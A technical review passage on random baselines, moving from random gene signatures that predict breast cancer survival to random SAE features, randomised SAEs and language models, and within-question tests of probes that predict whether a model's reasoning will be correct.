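Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*. They calculated a measure that they also called an empirical p-value for 48 published signatures, and 40 were significant by this measure. They concluded that the published signatures were more significant than their nominal p-values indicated.

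However, they kept each signature's genes fixed and shuffled the patients' labels 1,000 times. Shuffling breaks any connection between the signature and survival, so the test has the same null hypothesis as the nominal p-value. A signature that only measures proliferation would pass it easily. In their test 40 of 48 signatures passed, close to the 42 of 47 that Venet and colleagues had already confirmed by the nominal test, and neither result compares the signatures with random genes. They also report p-values mostly below 10⁻¹⁵, which 1,000 shuffles cannot support, and their formula can return zero because it omits the one usually added to the numerator and denominator.

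Saberi Ansar and colleagues also say that most random signatures fail their test. But they first correct for multiple comparisons, which can give many shuffled results the same value as the real one, and then count each tie against the signature. A moderately strong association can therefore fail because of the correction. Many of the pathways they found in the random signatures that passed concerned cell division, as one would expect if proliferation explains why random signatures work.

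### Direction and replication

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) raised more substantial objections in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*. They pointed out that the three unrelated signatures had hazard ratios of only 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8. The median for the 47 published signatures in the same patients was 3.8. Requiring a high hazard ratio will therefore exclude many random signatures that pass a significance test.

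Liu and colleagues also argued that a real signature should predict outcome in a particular direction, such as high expression predicting a worse outcome, whereas Venet and colleagues counted a difference in either direction. They estimated that requiring the right direction would halve the number of random sets that succeed, and that specifying which genes should rise and which should fall would halve it again. These two requirements would reduce the share of random sets that were significant from 77 per cent to about 19 per cent. But the share expected by chance would fall by the same factors, from 5 to 1.25 per cent, so random sets would still succeed about fifteen times as often as expected by chance.

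Their remaining objection was that a signature should work in several independent groups of patients. They tested the social defeat signature on new data and obtained hazard ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, so it essentially no longer predicted outcome. But all of these patients had HER2-positive tumours, which have unusually high levels of a growth receptor. Beck and colleagues found that proliferation genes have little association with survival in this type of cancer, so if the signature had worked by measuring proliferation, it should have failed in these patients. Its failure there doesn't show that it would fail in another general group of breast cancer patients.

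Venet and colleagues also repeated their main analyses in a second group of nearly 400 patients. Depending on the measure of survival, 45 to 52 per cent of the signatures in the public collection were still significantly associated with outcome, and about 30 per cent of the published breast cancer signatures beat the best 5 per cent of random sets. Replication rules out accidents of a particular sample, but not the effect of proliferation, which was present in both samples.

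Requiring replication still excludes many random signatures. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2014) reports a test of more than 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 of them predicted outcome in each of three groups of patients, and none also did so in a fourth. But a researcher who searches millions of candidates will still find some that predict outcome in three groups.

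Liu and colleagues recommended comparing a signature with random gene sets, as well as checking for replication and a high hazard ratio. They applied the comparison to their own 17-gene signature, using random sets with the same numbers of rising and falling genes. In three analyses with 1,000 random sets each, their signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd, while the social defeat signature ranked 124th, 363rd and 368th. If each ranking includes the signature itself, the empirical p-values are about 0.002, 0.012 and 0.002 for their signature and 0.12, 0.36 and 0.37 for the social defeat signature. These results show that the test can separate a signature with a plausible biological basis from one without.

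### Other cancers and tumour subtypes

Later researchers found the same problem outside breast cancer. Park and colleagues credit Goh and Wong (2018) with drawing attention to random signatures that outperform published ones in breast cancer and other diseases. In *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival is evident in multiple cancer types*, Shimoni (2018) tested 5,000 random sets of 64 genes in each of 34 datasets from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. In 17 of the datasets, significantly more than 5 per cent of the random sets predicted survival.

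Adjusting for proliferation removed the excess in only two of the 17 cancers, liver and pancreatic. In breast cancer, the share of random sets that predicted survival fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Even before the adjustment, random sets predicted survival much less often in these patients than in the Dutch patients. Shimoni's results therefore extend the finding that random genes can predict survival, but weaken the claim that proliferation generally explains it.

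Shimoni proposed that many datasets mix tumour subtypes. If two subtypes differ in the expression of many genes, almost any random set of genes will separate them. If the subtypes also differ in survival, the random set will predict survival. In a dataset that combined two kinds of brain tumour with very different outlooks, 99 per cent of random sets were significantly associated with survival. Seven other datasets had fewer significant random sets than expected by chance. Proliferation could hardly explain this shortfall, but it could arise if random genes consistently separated two subtypes with equal survival.

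Within each of five subtypes of breast cancer, between 3.6 and 7.4 per cent of random gene sets predicted survival, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance. Proliferation could still play a role, because subtypes can differ in how fast their cells divide. Wirapati and colleagues matched one of the main subtypes to low proliferation and another to high proliferation, so comparing patients within a subtype also removes much of the variation in proliferation.

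Dividing patients into smaller groups also makes any association harder to detect. To measure this effect, Shimoni used an algorithm to sort the tumours in the affected datasets into 106 clusters with similar gene expression, then compared these with 106 randomly chosen groups of the same sizes. The abnormal share of significant random gene sets disappeared in 65 of the clusters and 32 of the randomly chosen groups, so smaller samples could account for about half of the improvement.

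## Whether selected features predict better than random ones

Researchers used random baselines for probes before anyone compared sets of SAE features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomised the labels that a probe has to predict. Others have since randomised the choice of features, the SAE's weights or the language model's weights, and each of these four baselines tests a different claim.

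| Random element | What a good score on the random version shows |
|---|---|
| Labels | The probe is flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels |
| Choice of features from a trained SAE | Selecting the features added little |
| Weights of the SAE | Training the SAE added little |
| Weights of the language model | The score does not depend on what the model learned |

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang built a control task by assigning each distinct word a random label and using it wherever the word occurred. If "run" got the noun label, it counted as a noun in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

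Suppose two probes both identify the part of speech of 97 per cent of words, but one scores 92 per cent on the control task and the other 70 per cent. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, so it is 5 points for the first probe and 27 for the second. The first probe can learn almost any labelling, so its 97 per cent is weak evidence about the activations. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

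High selectivity rules out a probe that could have learned any labelling, but the probe may still have found only a generic signal. Suppose a probe predicts wrong answers by detecting difficulty. If a researcher replaces the labels with one coin flip per question, accuracy on new questions will fall to about 50 per cent, because nothing in the activations predicts a coin flip. The probe will look highly selective even though it detects only difficulty. To test for this, the researcher has to keep the real labels and randomise the features, as Venet and colleagues did with genes.

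### Random features from the same SAE

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compared how well selected and random features predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on eight datasets covering common sense, popular misconceptions, science, medicine, academic subjects and factual claims. They also varied the prompt wording and answer order. On average, the smaller model answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly and the larger one 58.6 per cent.

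Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations (Chen et al., 2026). It selects 100 SAE features according to how strongly their directions favour the correct answer letter or its closest rival. A logistic regression on these features then predicts whether the answer is wrong. As a baseline, they drew ten random sets of 100 features from those active on the data.

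Averaged over 32 combinations of dataset, model and SAE size, the selected features reached an AUROC of 0.775 and the random ones 0.761, so the random features achieved 95 per cent of the selected features' improvement over chance. Ten random sets are too few to show an advantage in any single combination, because even if the selected features beat all ten, the empirical p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

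However, HalluSAE chooses features for their apparent influence on the answer, not for their correlation with errors. The result shows that this is a poor way to find unusually predictive features. Features chosen for their correlation with errors might beat random ones by a wider margin.

### Four artifact scores

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether features followed superficial properties of the questions. They calculated four scores for each feature.

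| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Option letter | How much activation depends on which letter is correct, for the same question and template |
| Prompt | How much activation depends on the template, for the same question and answer order |
| Permutation | The share of variation that remains within a question and template, where only the answer order changes |
| Text | The strongest association with text length, number of choices, topic and similar properties |

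They converted each of a feature's four scores to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting. They used the highest percentile as the feature's artifact risk, because a strong link to any one of these properties is enough to cast doubt on a feature. The HalluSAE classifiers gave a nonzero weight to 711 features. Of these, 679 (95.5 per cent) exceeded the risk limit of 0.80 in every setting where a classifier used them.

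The 95.5 per cent failure rate for HalluSAE features also needs to be compared with the rate for all tested features. Because the scores are percentiles, a fifth of all tested features exceed 0.80 on each one. If the four scores were independent, 59 per cent of features (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail on at least one, and the share could not exceed 80 per cent however the scores were related. The HalluSAE features therefore follow these properties more than most features do, but the excess is smaller than it appears from the 95.5 per cent alone. Failing the test also doesn't show that a feature predicts errors because of the artifact.

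### Why a large random set can predict well

The explanation is similar to the one for genes. Suppose a generic factor G, such as difficulty, tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. Let D be the difference between the averages of G for wrong and right answers, in units of the standard deviation within each group. Each feature measures G with some noise of its own, and q is the variance of that noise relative to the variance that comes from G. If everything follows a normal distribution and the noise is independent, the average of k features predicts wrong answers with

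AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d = D / √(1 + q/k)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d approaches D as k grows. The table uses illustrative values, with D = 1.1, q = 20 for random features, and q = 2 for features selected because they follow G closely.

| Number of features | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

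Selected features predict much better than random ones when each set has one feature, but hardly better when each has a thousand. Neither set can exceed 0.78, because both lack information about errors beyond G. A researcher who compares sets of only one size, especially a large one, may therefore miss a real difference in the quality of individual features.

The same calculation applies if G is a specific property that many features carry. If a model's representation of deception overlapped with thousands of SAE features, a large random set would detect deception too. A strong random baseline therefore shows that the selected features are replaceable, but not that the signal is generic. Showing that it is generic requires measuring the suspected factor and adjusting for it, as Venet and colleagues did with proliferation.

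One result from Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggests that uncertainty played a part. At the last token of the prompt, SAE features explained a median of 28.5 per cent of the variance in how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer letters, a measure of its uncertainty, but only 11.7 per cent of the variance in its preference for the correct answer over the strongest wrong one.

### Matching how often features are active

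A random set with the same number of features can still be an unfair comparison, because some features are active far more often than others. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong. One feature is active on only 1 per cent of prompts, and the model gets all of them wrong. Another is active on 66 per cent of the prompts that get wrong answers and 50 per cent of those that get right ones. If each feature is simply on or off, the first has an AUROC of 0.51 and the second 0.58. The first is a much more reliable sign of a wrong answer, but it is active too rarely to raise the AUROC much.

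A signature made of rare, specific features could therefore predict worse than random features that are active more often. In the HalluSAE comparison, the selected features were probably the more active ones. The HalluSAE features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues later tested by intervention were active in a median of 58 per cent of cases, compared with 0.13 per cent for the random features. If the sets used for prediction differed similarly, HalluSAE had an advantage unrelated to how well it selects features, and its lead of 0.014 might disappear against equally active random features. The text score may also penalise frequent features more, because a feature that is zero on nearly every prompt can hardly correlate strongly with text length.

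Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match activation frequency exactly. A fairer baseline would replace each selected feature with a random one that is active about as often.

### Whether changing a feature changes the answer

Selected features might predict little better than random ones but still have more influence on what the model does. To test this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed features one at a time. They made their own selection from 81,304 features with some predictive value. Only 2,205 passed the artifact limit and several other requirements, such as predictive evidence from at least two datasets. They narrowed these to 55 by ranking them by predictive evidence and then by their apparent effect on the answer.

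For each feature, they took up to ten test prompts on which it was most active. They set the feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They then measured the change in the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its highest score for a wrong letter.

For edits to the question or the answer options, selected features changed the margin by an average of 0.187, regardless of direction, compared with 0.146 for random features. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.014 to 0.067. At the last token of the prompt, random features had the larger effect, 0.237 compared with 0.154 for selected features. After adjustment for edit size and other differences, selected features kept a clear advantage only for edits to the answer options.

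The answer rarely changed. Where the model had been wrong, edits to the question or options produced the right answer in 0.189 per cent of cases with selected features and 0.058 per cent with random ones. The interval for this difference excluded zero, but the threefold ratio comes from very few prompts. Each pair of a feature and a prompt received five different edits, so the selected features' 35 corrections came from only 14 pairs. The random features' 8 corrections came from 8 pairs. Counted by pair, the rates are 0.17 per cent for selected features (14 of 8,256) and 0.14 per cent for random ones (8 of 5,709). The selected features also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones.

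If a feature caused errors, changing it should push the model in the same direction even when the options swap places or the prompt format changes. The selected features were not detectably more consistent than random ones. Larger edits did not reliably have larger effects either, as the change in the margin grew steadily with the size of the edit in only 51.8 per cent of pairs.

The HalluSAE features changed the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, about seven times as much as random features. But they corrected 0.33 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 0.35 per cent for random features. Their large effect on the margin may be partly due to how often they are active, so it is weak evidence that these features cause the errors.

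### SAEs with random parts

Random features from a trained SAE still benefit from the SAE's training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much that training contributes by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. They trained ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the features' directions stayed random.
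- In the soft-frozen version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).
- In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what activates each feature stayed random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds could learn.

The researchers used four measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. Interpretability is how well one language model can predict which passages activate a feature, using another model's description of it. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, from the few features that best separate examples with and without it. Causal editing tests whether replacing feature values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts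 about Paris.

Korznikov and colleagues report that the frozen versions match trained SAEs. The frozen versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Their explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for trained SAEs. These frozen scores come from more than one version. The following results are for one common type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

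| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Each restricted version fell well short of the trained SAE on at least one measure. Across all models and versions, the trained SAE was significantly better at single-feature probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at causal editing in 20 of 30.

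The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for probing, because a probe uses the encoder's output and the frozen-decoder version still has a trained encoder. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Across two types of SAE and three model layers, single-feature accuracy was 5 to 12 points lower with a random encoder than with the trained SAE. In the table, the gap is wider with five features than with one, so a trained SAE's advantage doesn't always shrink as more features are used. These concepts are easier to predict than errors, which leaves more room for good features to improve the score.

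The soft-frozen features are also not fully random, because training could move them a long way towards a meaningful direction. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of 0.31 to another direction, the causal editing score was still 0.68.

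Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general. Their test on artificial data supports this criticism. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

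### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had another language model describe a sample of 100 features from each SAE.

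For the largest model, the descriptions predicted where features were active about as well with random weights as with trained ones. In a further control, each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so repeated tokens no longer shared a representation. The descriptions then predicted activity little better than chance. The interpretable features in the random models therefore seem to depend on which tokens are in the input, which is information a random network can pass on without having learned anything.

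Features in the random models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference, because the description "active on the word *sorry*" is as easy to check as "active on apologies".

The similarity did not hold for the smallest Pythia models, where random weights gave noticeably lower scores. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that the scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess-playing models much better when the weights were trained than when they were random. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare words already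 correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

### Selected features against all the activations

Selected features that beat random ones could still be a poor choice if an ordinary probe on the full activations did better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

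Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, the simulated researcher chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. They expected SAE features to help more when data were poor, so they tried very small training sets, unbalanced classes and mislabelled examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

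They also tested the probes on eight datasets whose text differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the full activations, which agrees with what Smith and colleagues found for harmful prompts.

### Where trained features clearly win

Trained features show their clearest advantage over random ones in research on clinical trials. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, describes a system that predicts from a trial's registered plan whether the trial will finish or stop early. The system uses an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shen compared this SAE with a dictionary of 65,536 random directions, keeping only the 24 most active features from each for every token. The two sets therefore had the same average activation frequency, although individual features could differ in how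 often they were active.

Medical experts had labelled the eligibility rules of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen used half of the trials to choose the single feature that detected it best, then tested that feature on the other half. SAE features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for the random directions.

SAE features were also easier to name than random directions. One language model proposed a name for each feature that the outcome probe had selected, and a second had to use the name to pick out passages where the feature was active. For the probe that predicted whether a trial would finish, 46 per cent of the SAE features passed, compared with 20 per cent of the random directions. In a harder test that included passages where the feature was only weakly active, 25 per cent of the SAE features and 4 per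 cent of the random directions passed.

The probe on SAE features was not clearly better than the probe on random directions at predicting whether a trial would finish. This is what we would expect if many features carry information about the outcome. Training the SAE made individual features much better at detecting particular concepts, but a probe that combined many features could predict the outcome about as well without that training.

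## Whether correctness probes read the attempt or the difficulty of the question

Random SAE features predicted wrong answers nearly as well as selected ones, as one would expect if a broad factor such as difficulty affects many features. Comparing several attempts at the same question tests for difficulty more directly. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A probe that detects only difficulty cannot distinguish the two attempts.

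Probes that predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning will end in the right answer have high published scores. Bulut cites AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. David (2025) reported 0.84 after four tokens of the attempt. At the top of the range, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.955 for a linear probe on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 100 examples.

However, a probe trained on competition mathematics in the same paper scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on school science questions. The paper concludes that the model represents errors along different directions in different subjects. The probe may instead have learned to recognize hard mathematics problems, which would not help with science. The paper also compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, using activations from the whole attempt. Bulut reports that their probe scores differed by as little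 as 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 if the scores follow normal distributions.

### Splitting the AUROC by question

Here the AUROC is an average over all pairs of a successful and a failed attempt, with half credit for a tie. Some pairs come from the same question and the rest from different questions. If λ is the share from the same question, the average splits into two parts:

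pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

A score that depends only on the question, such as its estimated difficulty, is the same for every attempt at that question, so every same-question pair is a tie and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe can reliably exceed 0.5 within questions only if its score reflects some information about the attempt.

With one attempt per question, as in David's data, λ is zero and the within-question part drops out of the formula.

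For example, suppose a model attempts an easy and a hard question ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the easy question and once on the hard one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. A score that depends only on the question, and is higher for the easy one, earns the following credit:

| Success on | Failure on | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
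| hard question | easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| easy question | easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| hard question | hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Eighteen of the 100 pairs compare attempts at the same question, which makes λ 0.18. The within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.90. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might use this score to pick the best of ten attempts at one question, but the choice would be random.

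λ becomes much smaller with more questions, falling to 0.0036 for fifty easy and fifty hard questions of the same kind. The score above would still have a pooled AUROC of 0.90, and ranking every same-question pair correctly would raise it only to 0.902. A pooled AUROC can therefore be nearly the same whether or not the score separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

The proportions are similar in real data. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) applies the same split to measures of a model's certainty about its next token. On average, 99.05 per cent of the pairs came from different questions. One measure, the gap between the model's scores for its leading candidates, had an AUROC of 0.801 between questions, 0.583 within them and 0.799 when pooled. The between-question AUROC was higher than the within-question AUROC in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

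Within-question evaluation requires several attempts at each question, and only questions with both successes and failures contribute. With only one attempt per question, researchers can use a question-only baseline instead. They train one predictor on information about the question and another on the same information plus the probe's signal, then compare the two on new questions. This comparison can mislead if the baseline measures difficulty poorly. For example, if the baseline uses little besides the question's length, the probe's signal may improve predictions by measuring difficulty more accurately, without detecting anything about the attempt.

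### How well difficulty alone predicts success

Bulut tested how well difficulty predicts correctness, using 192,315 public answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut predicted whether each answer was correct from the success rate of the other answers to the same problem, without using the text of the answer or the problem. For 92 per cent of the problems there was only one other answer, so the prediction depended only on whether that answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.873, well inside the published range for probes.

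Bulut repeated the calculation on 64 graduate-level science questions, each with 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B, and got 0.917. The result is therefore not limited to mathematics, even though lucky guesses make success harder to predict on multiple-choice questions like these.

These figures show that difficulty could account for the published scores, but not that it does. The predictor uses the graded results of other attempts, which a monitor would not have for a new question. AUROC also depends on how much difficulty varies within a dataset, so a score on one dataset is only a rough guide to how well difficulty could predict correctness on another.

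Difficulty can explain a probe's success only if the activations also encode it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) provides evidence that they do while a model is writing its solution. The paper averages activations over several attempts at each problem, which removes much of what is specific to one attempt, and also removes the linear effect of the solution's length. At the best layer and position, linear probes on reasoning models still explained between 22 and 37 per cent of the variation in difficulty among programming problems, well above what simple properties of the prompt, such as its word count, could explain.

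### An early probe tested within questions

Bulut then reconstructed David's result on data that allowed both kinds of comparison. The data came from a public collection of 128 competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Bulut ran the text of 6,480 attempts through a compressed copy of the model and trained linear probes on its activations at ten points between the 4th and the 512th token.

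After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut tested the same probe within questions on the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, using all 256 attempts at each. The average within-question AUROC was 0.496 (95 per cent interval 0.466 to 0.527). This average gives more weight to problems with more failures; weighting by the number of pairs, as in the formula above, gives 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562). The within-question AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points.

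The pooled AUROC also fell as the attempts went on, to 0.678 after 8 tokens, 0.586 after 16 and about 0.55 after 128. A probe that detected how an attempt was going should improve with more tokens. Bulut attributes the fall to information about the prompt that is still present in the first few activations and then fades. In the study of programming problems, difficulty remained readable during the solution, so this fading may depend on the model, the layer or how researchers average activations.

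A probe trained on all problems together may fail to separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem for another reason. Differences between problems are large and predict success well, so the probe may learn those differences instead of a weaker signal about the attempt. After seeing the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation and retrained the probe. It was still at chance after 4 tokens, reached 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) after 32 tokens, and was between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points.

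Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. After four tokens, the probes for three problems had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92, while the average over all 22 was at chance. These three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had sometimes answered without working through the problem. In the third, right and wrong attempts were about equally long, so the probe must have picked up some other early difference. Luck is an unlikely explanation for two of the three problems, because their scores stayed above 0.74 at every point tested. The remaining high score could be luck, since Bulut searched 22 problems and the highest score ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 when the outcomes were shuffled within each problem.

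An AUROC near 0.5 can also result from a mistake in the test. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes checks for this in a study of AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns. The probes use activations taken after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the paper evaluates them on different attempts at the same task. It also runs the evaluation on a feature that encodes the outcome, on random noise and on shuffled labels. A working test should give a high score for the first and about 0.5 for the other two.

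### Early signals added to a question-only baseline

In Bulut's other test, two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted competition problems of intermediate difficulty. The question-only baseline used each problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple properties of its text and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens to the baseline, such as the model's average uncertainty and how much its activations changed from one token to the next. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on held-out problems.

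The early signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167. This is not a clear improvement, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial one. For a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78, and the interval for the change again included zero.

The test had little power to find an effect because it contained only 33 attempts. For the 16 by Gemma, the baseline already had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, so the early signals could not improve it. For the 17 by Ministral, the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76, which might be a real gain or noise. When Bulut left out the official difficulty level, the baseline improved to 0.914 instead of getting worse as expected, so differences of this size are evidently within the noise. The 15 summaries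 also discard most of what the activations contain, so a probe on the full activations might have found more.

Bulut regards the within-question result from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the stronger evidence, though it covers only mathematics and one fairly small model. Bulut also limits the claim to early points in an attempt and says that probes may do better at places where the model states an intermediate answer.

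### Evidence for a signal within questions

Other researchers have found within-question signals that are clearly above chance. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model answered each question ten times. On two groups of about 1,000 questions that the model answered both correctly and incorrectly, a probe had within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637 (about ±0.02). The probe did worse within questions than overall on every dataset, and the paper attributes the probe's overall success mainly to differences between questions. The share of the ten samples that gave the same answer predicted correctness about as well, at 0.637 and 0.669, but calculating it requires all ten samples, while the probe scores each answer separately.

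The highest within-question score comes from Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that, unusually, runs the same 48 layers four times on every token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied the model on artificial logic questions, each of which gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

In an earlier test, Kirin used activations from all the text before the model's final-answer line. But on 510 of the questions, 56 per cent of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe could therefore have succeeded by checking a stated answer rather than predicting whether the attempt would be correct. For the new test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens and only attempts that had not stated an answer by then.

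On the first set of questions, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. But a baseline that used only the length of the question and the number of steps in its proof reached 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder questions and included six facts about each question in the baseline. On these questions, the baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (interval −0.006 to +0.109).

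Kirin also tried a stronger baseline that included the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The first 48 tokens still added 0.049, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.089. This is weak evidence that those tokens carry some information about the attempt. The result depended on how the software happened to divide the questions for training, and the interval excluded zero in 22 of 31 possible divisions.

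The within-question comparison gave a clearer result for this model and task, but not elsewhere:

| Questions and model | Same-question pairs | Within-question AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, first set, Ouro-RLTT | 209 | 0.68 | 0.602 to 0.755 |
| Logic, second set, Ouro-RLTT, held-out questions | 73 | 0.740 | 0.636 to 0.831 |
| Logic, second set, Ouro-RLTT, all questions | 237 | 0.71 | 0.646 to 0.767 |
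| School mathematics, Ouro-RLTT | 253 | 0.53 | 0.450 to 0.613 |
| Logic, second set, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 102 | 0.57 | 0.462 to 0.673 |

Kirin had planned the test on 73 held-out pairs but added the first and third rows after seeing its result. The last two intervals include 0.5 but are also compatible with a modest signal. The model was right on about 95 per cent of the mathematics problems, which left few failures to study. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a closely related model, had often written little reasoning when Kirin applied the probe.

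The successful probe seems to have detected attempts that would rush to an answer. In 78 per cent of the 237 pairs from the second set of logic questions, the wrong attempt gave its final answer earlier than the right one. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 76 per cent of the pairs where the wrong attempt answered earlier, but in only 52 per cent of the others. Two of Bulut's three exceptional problems fit this pattern, as their failed attempts were much shorter than their successful ones.

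The text contained much the same information as the activations. A simple classifier based on words and character sequences in the prompt and the first 48 tokens ranked 75 per cent of the 73 held-out pairs correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the probe. This is good evidence that the beginning of an attempt can predict its outcome when difficulty is equal, but it does not show that the prediction requires activations.

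In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted failed attempts at hard mathematics problems by their cause. The attempts came from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. If it hardly ever succeeded from any point, they classed the failure as a capability gap. If it could still succeed from every point tested, they classed it as a near miss. In the remaining cases, one step had turned a promising attempt into a hopeless one.

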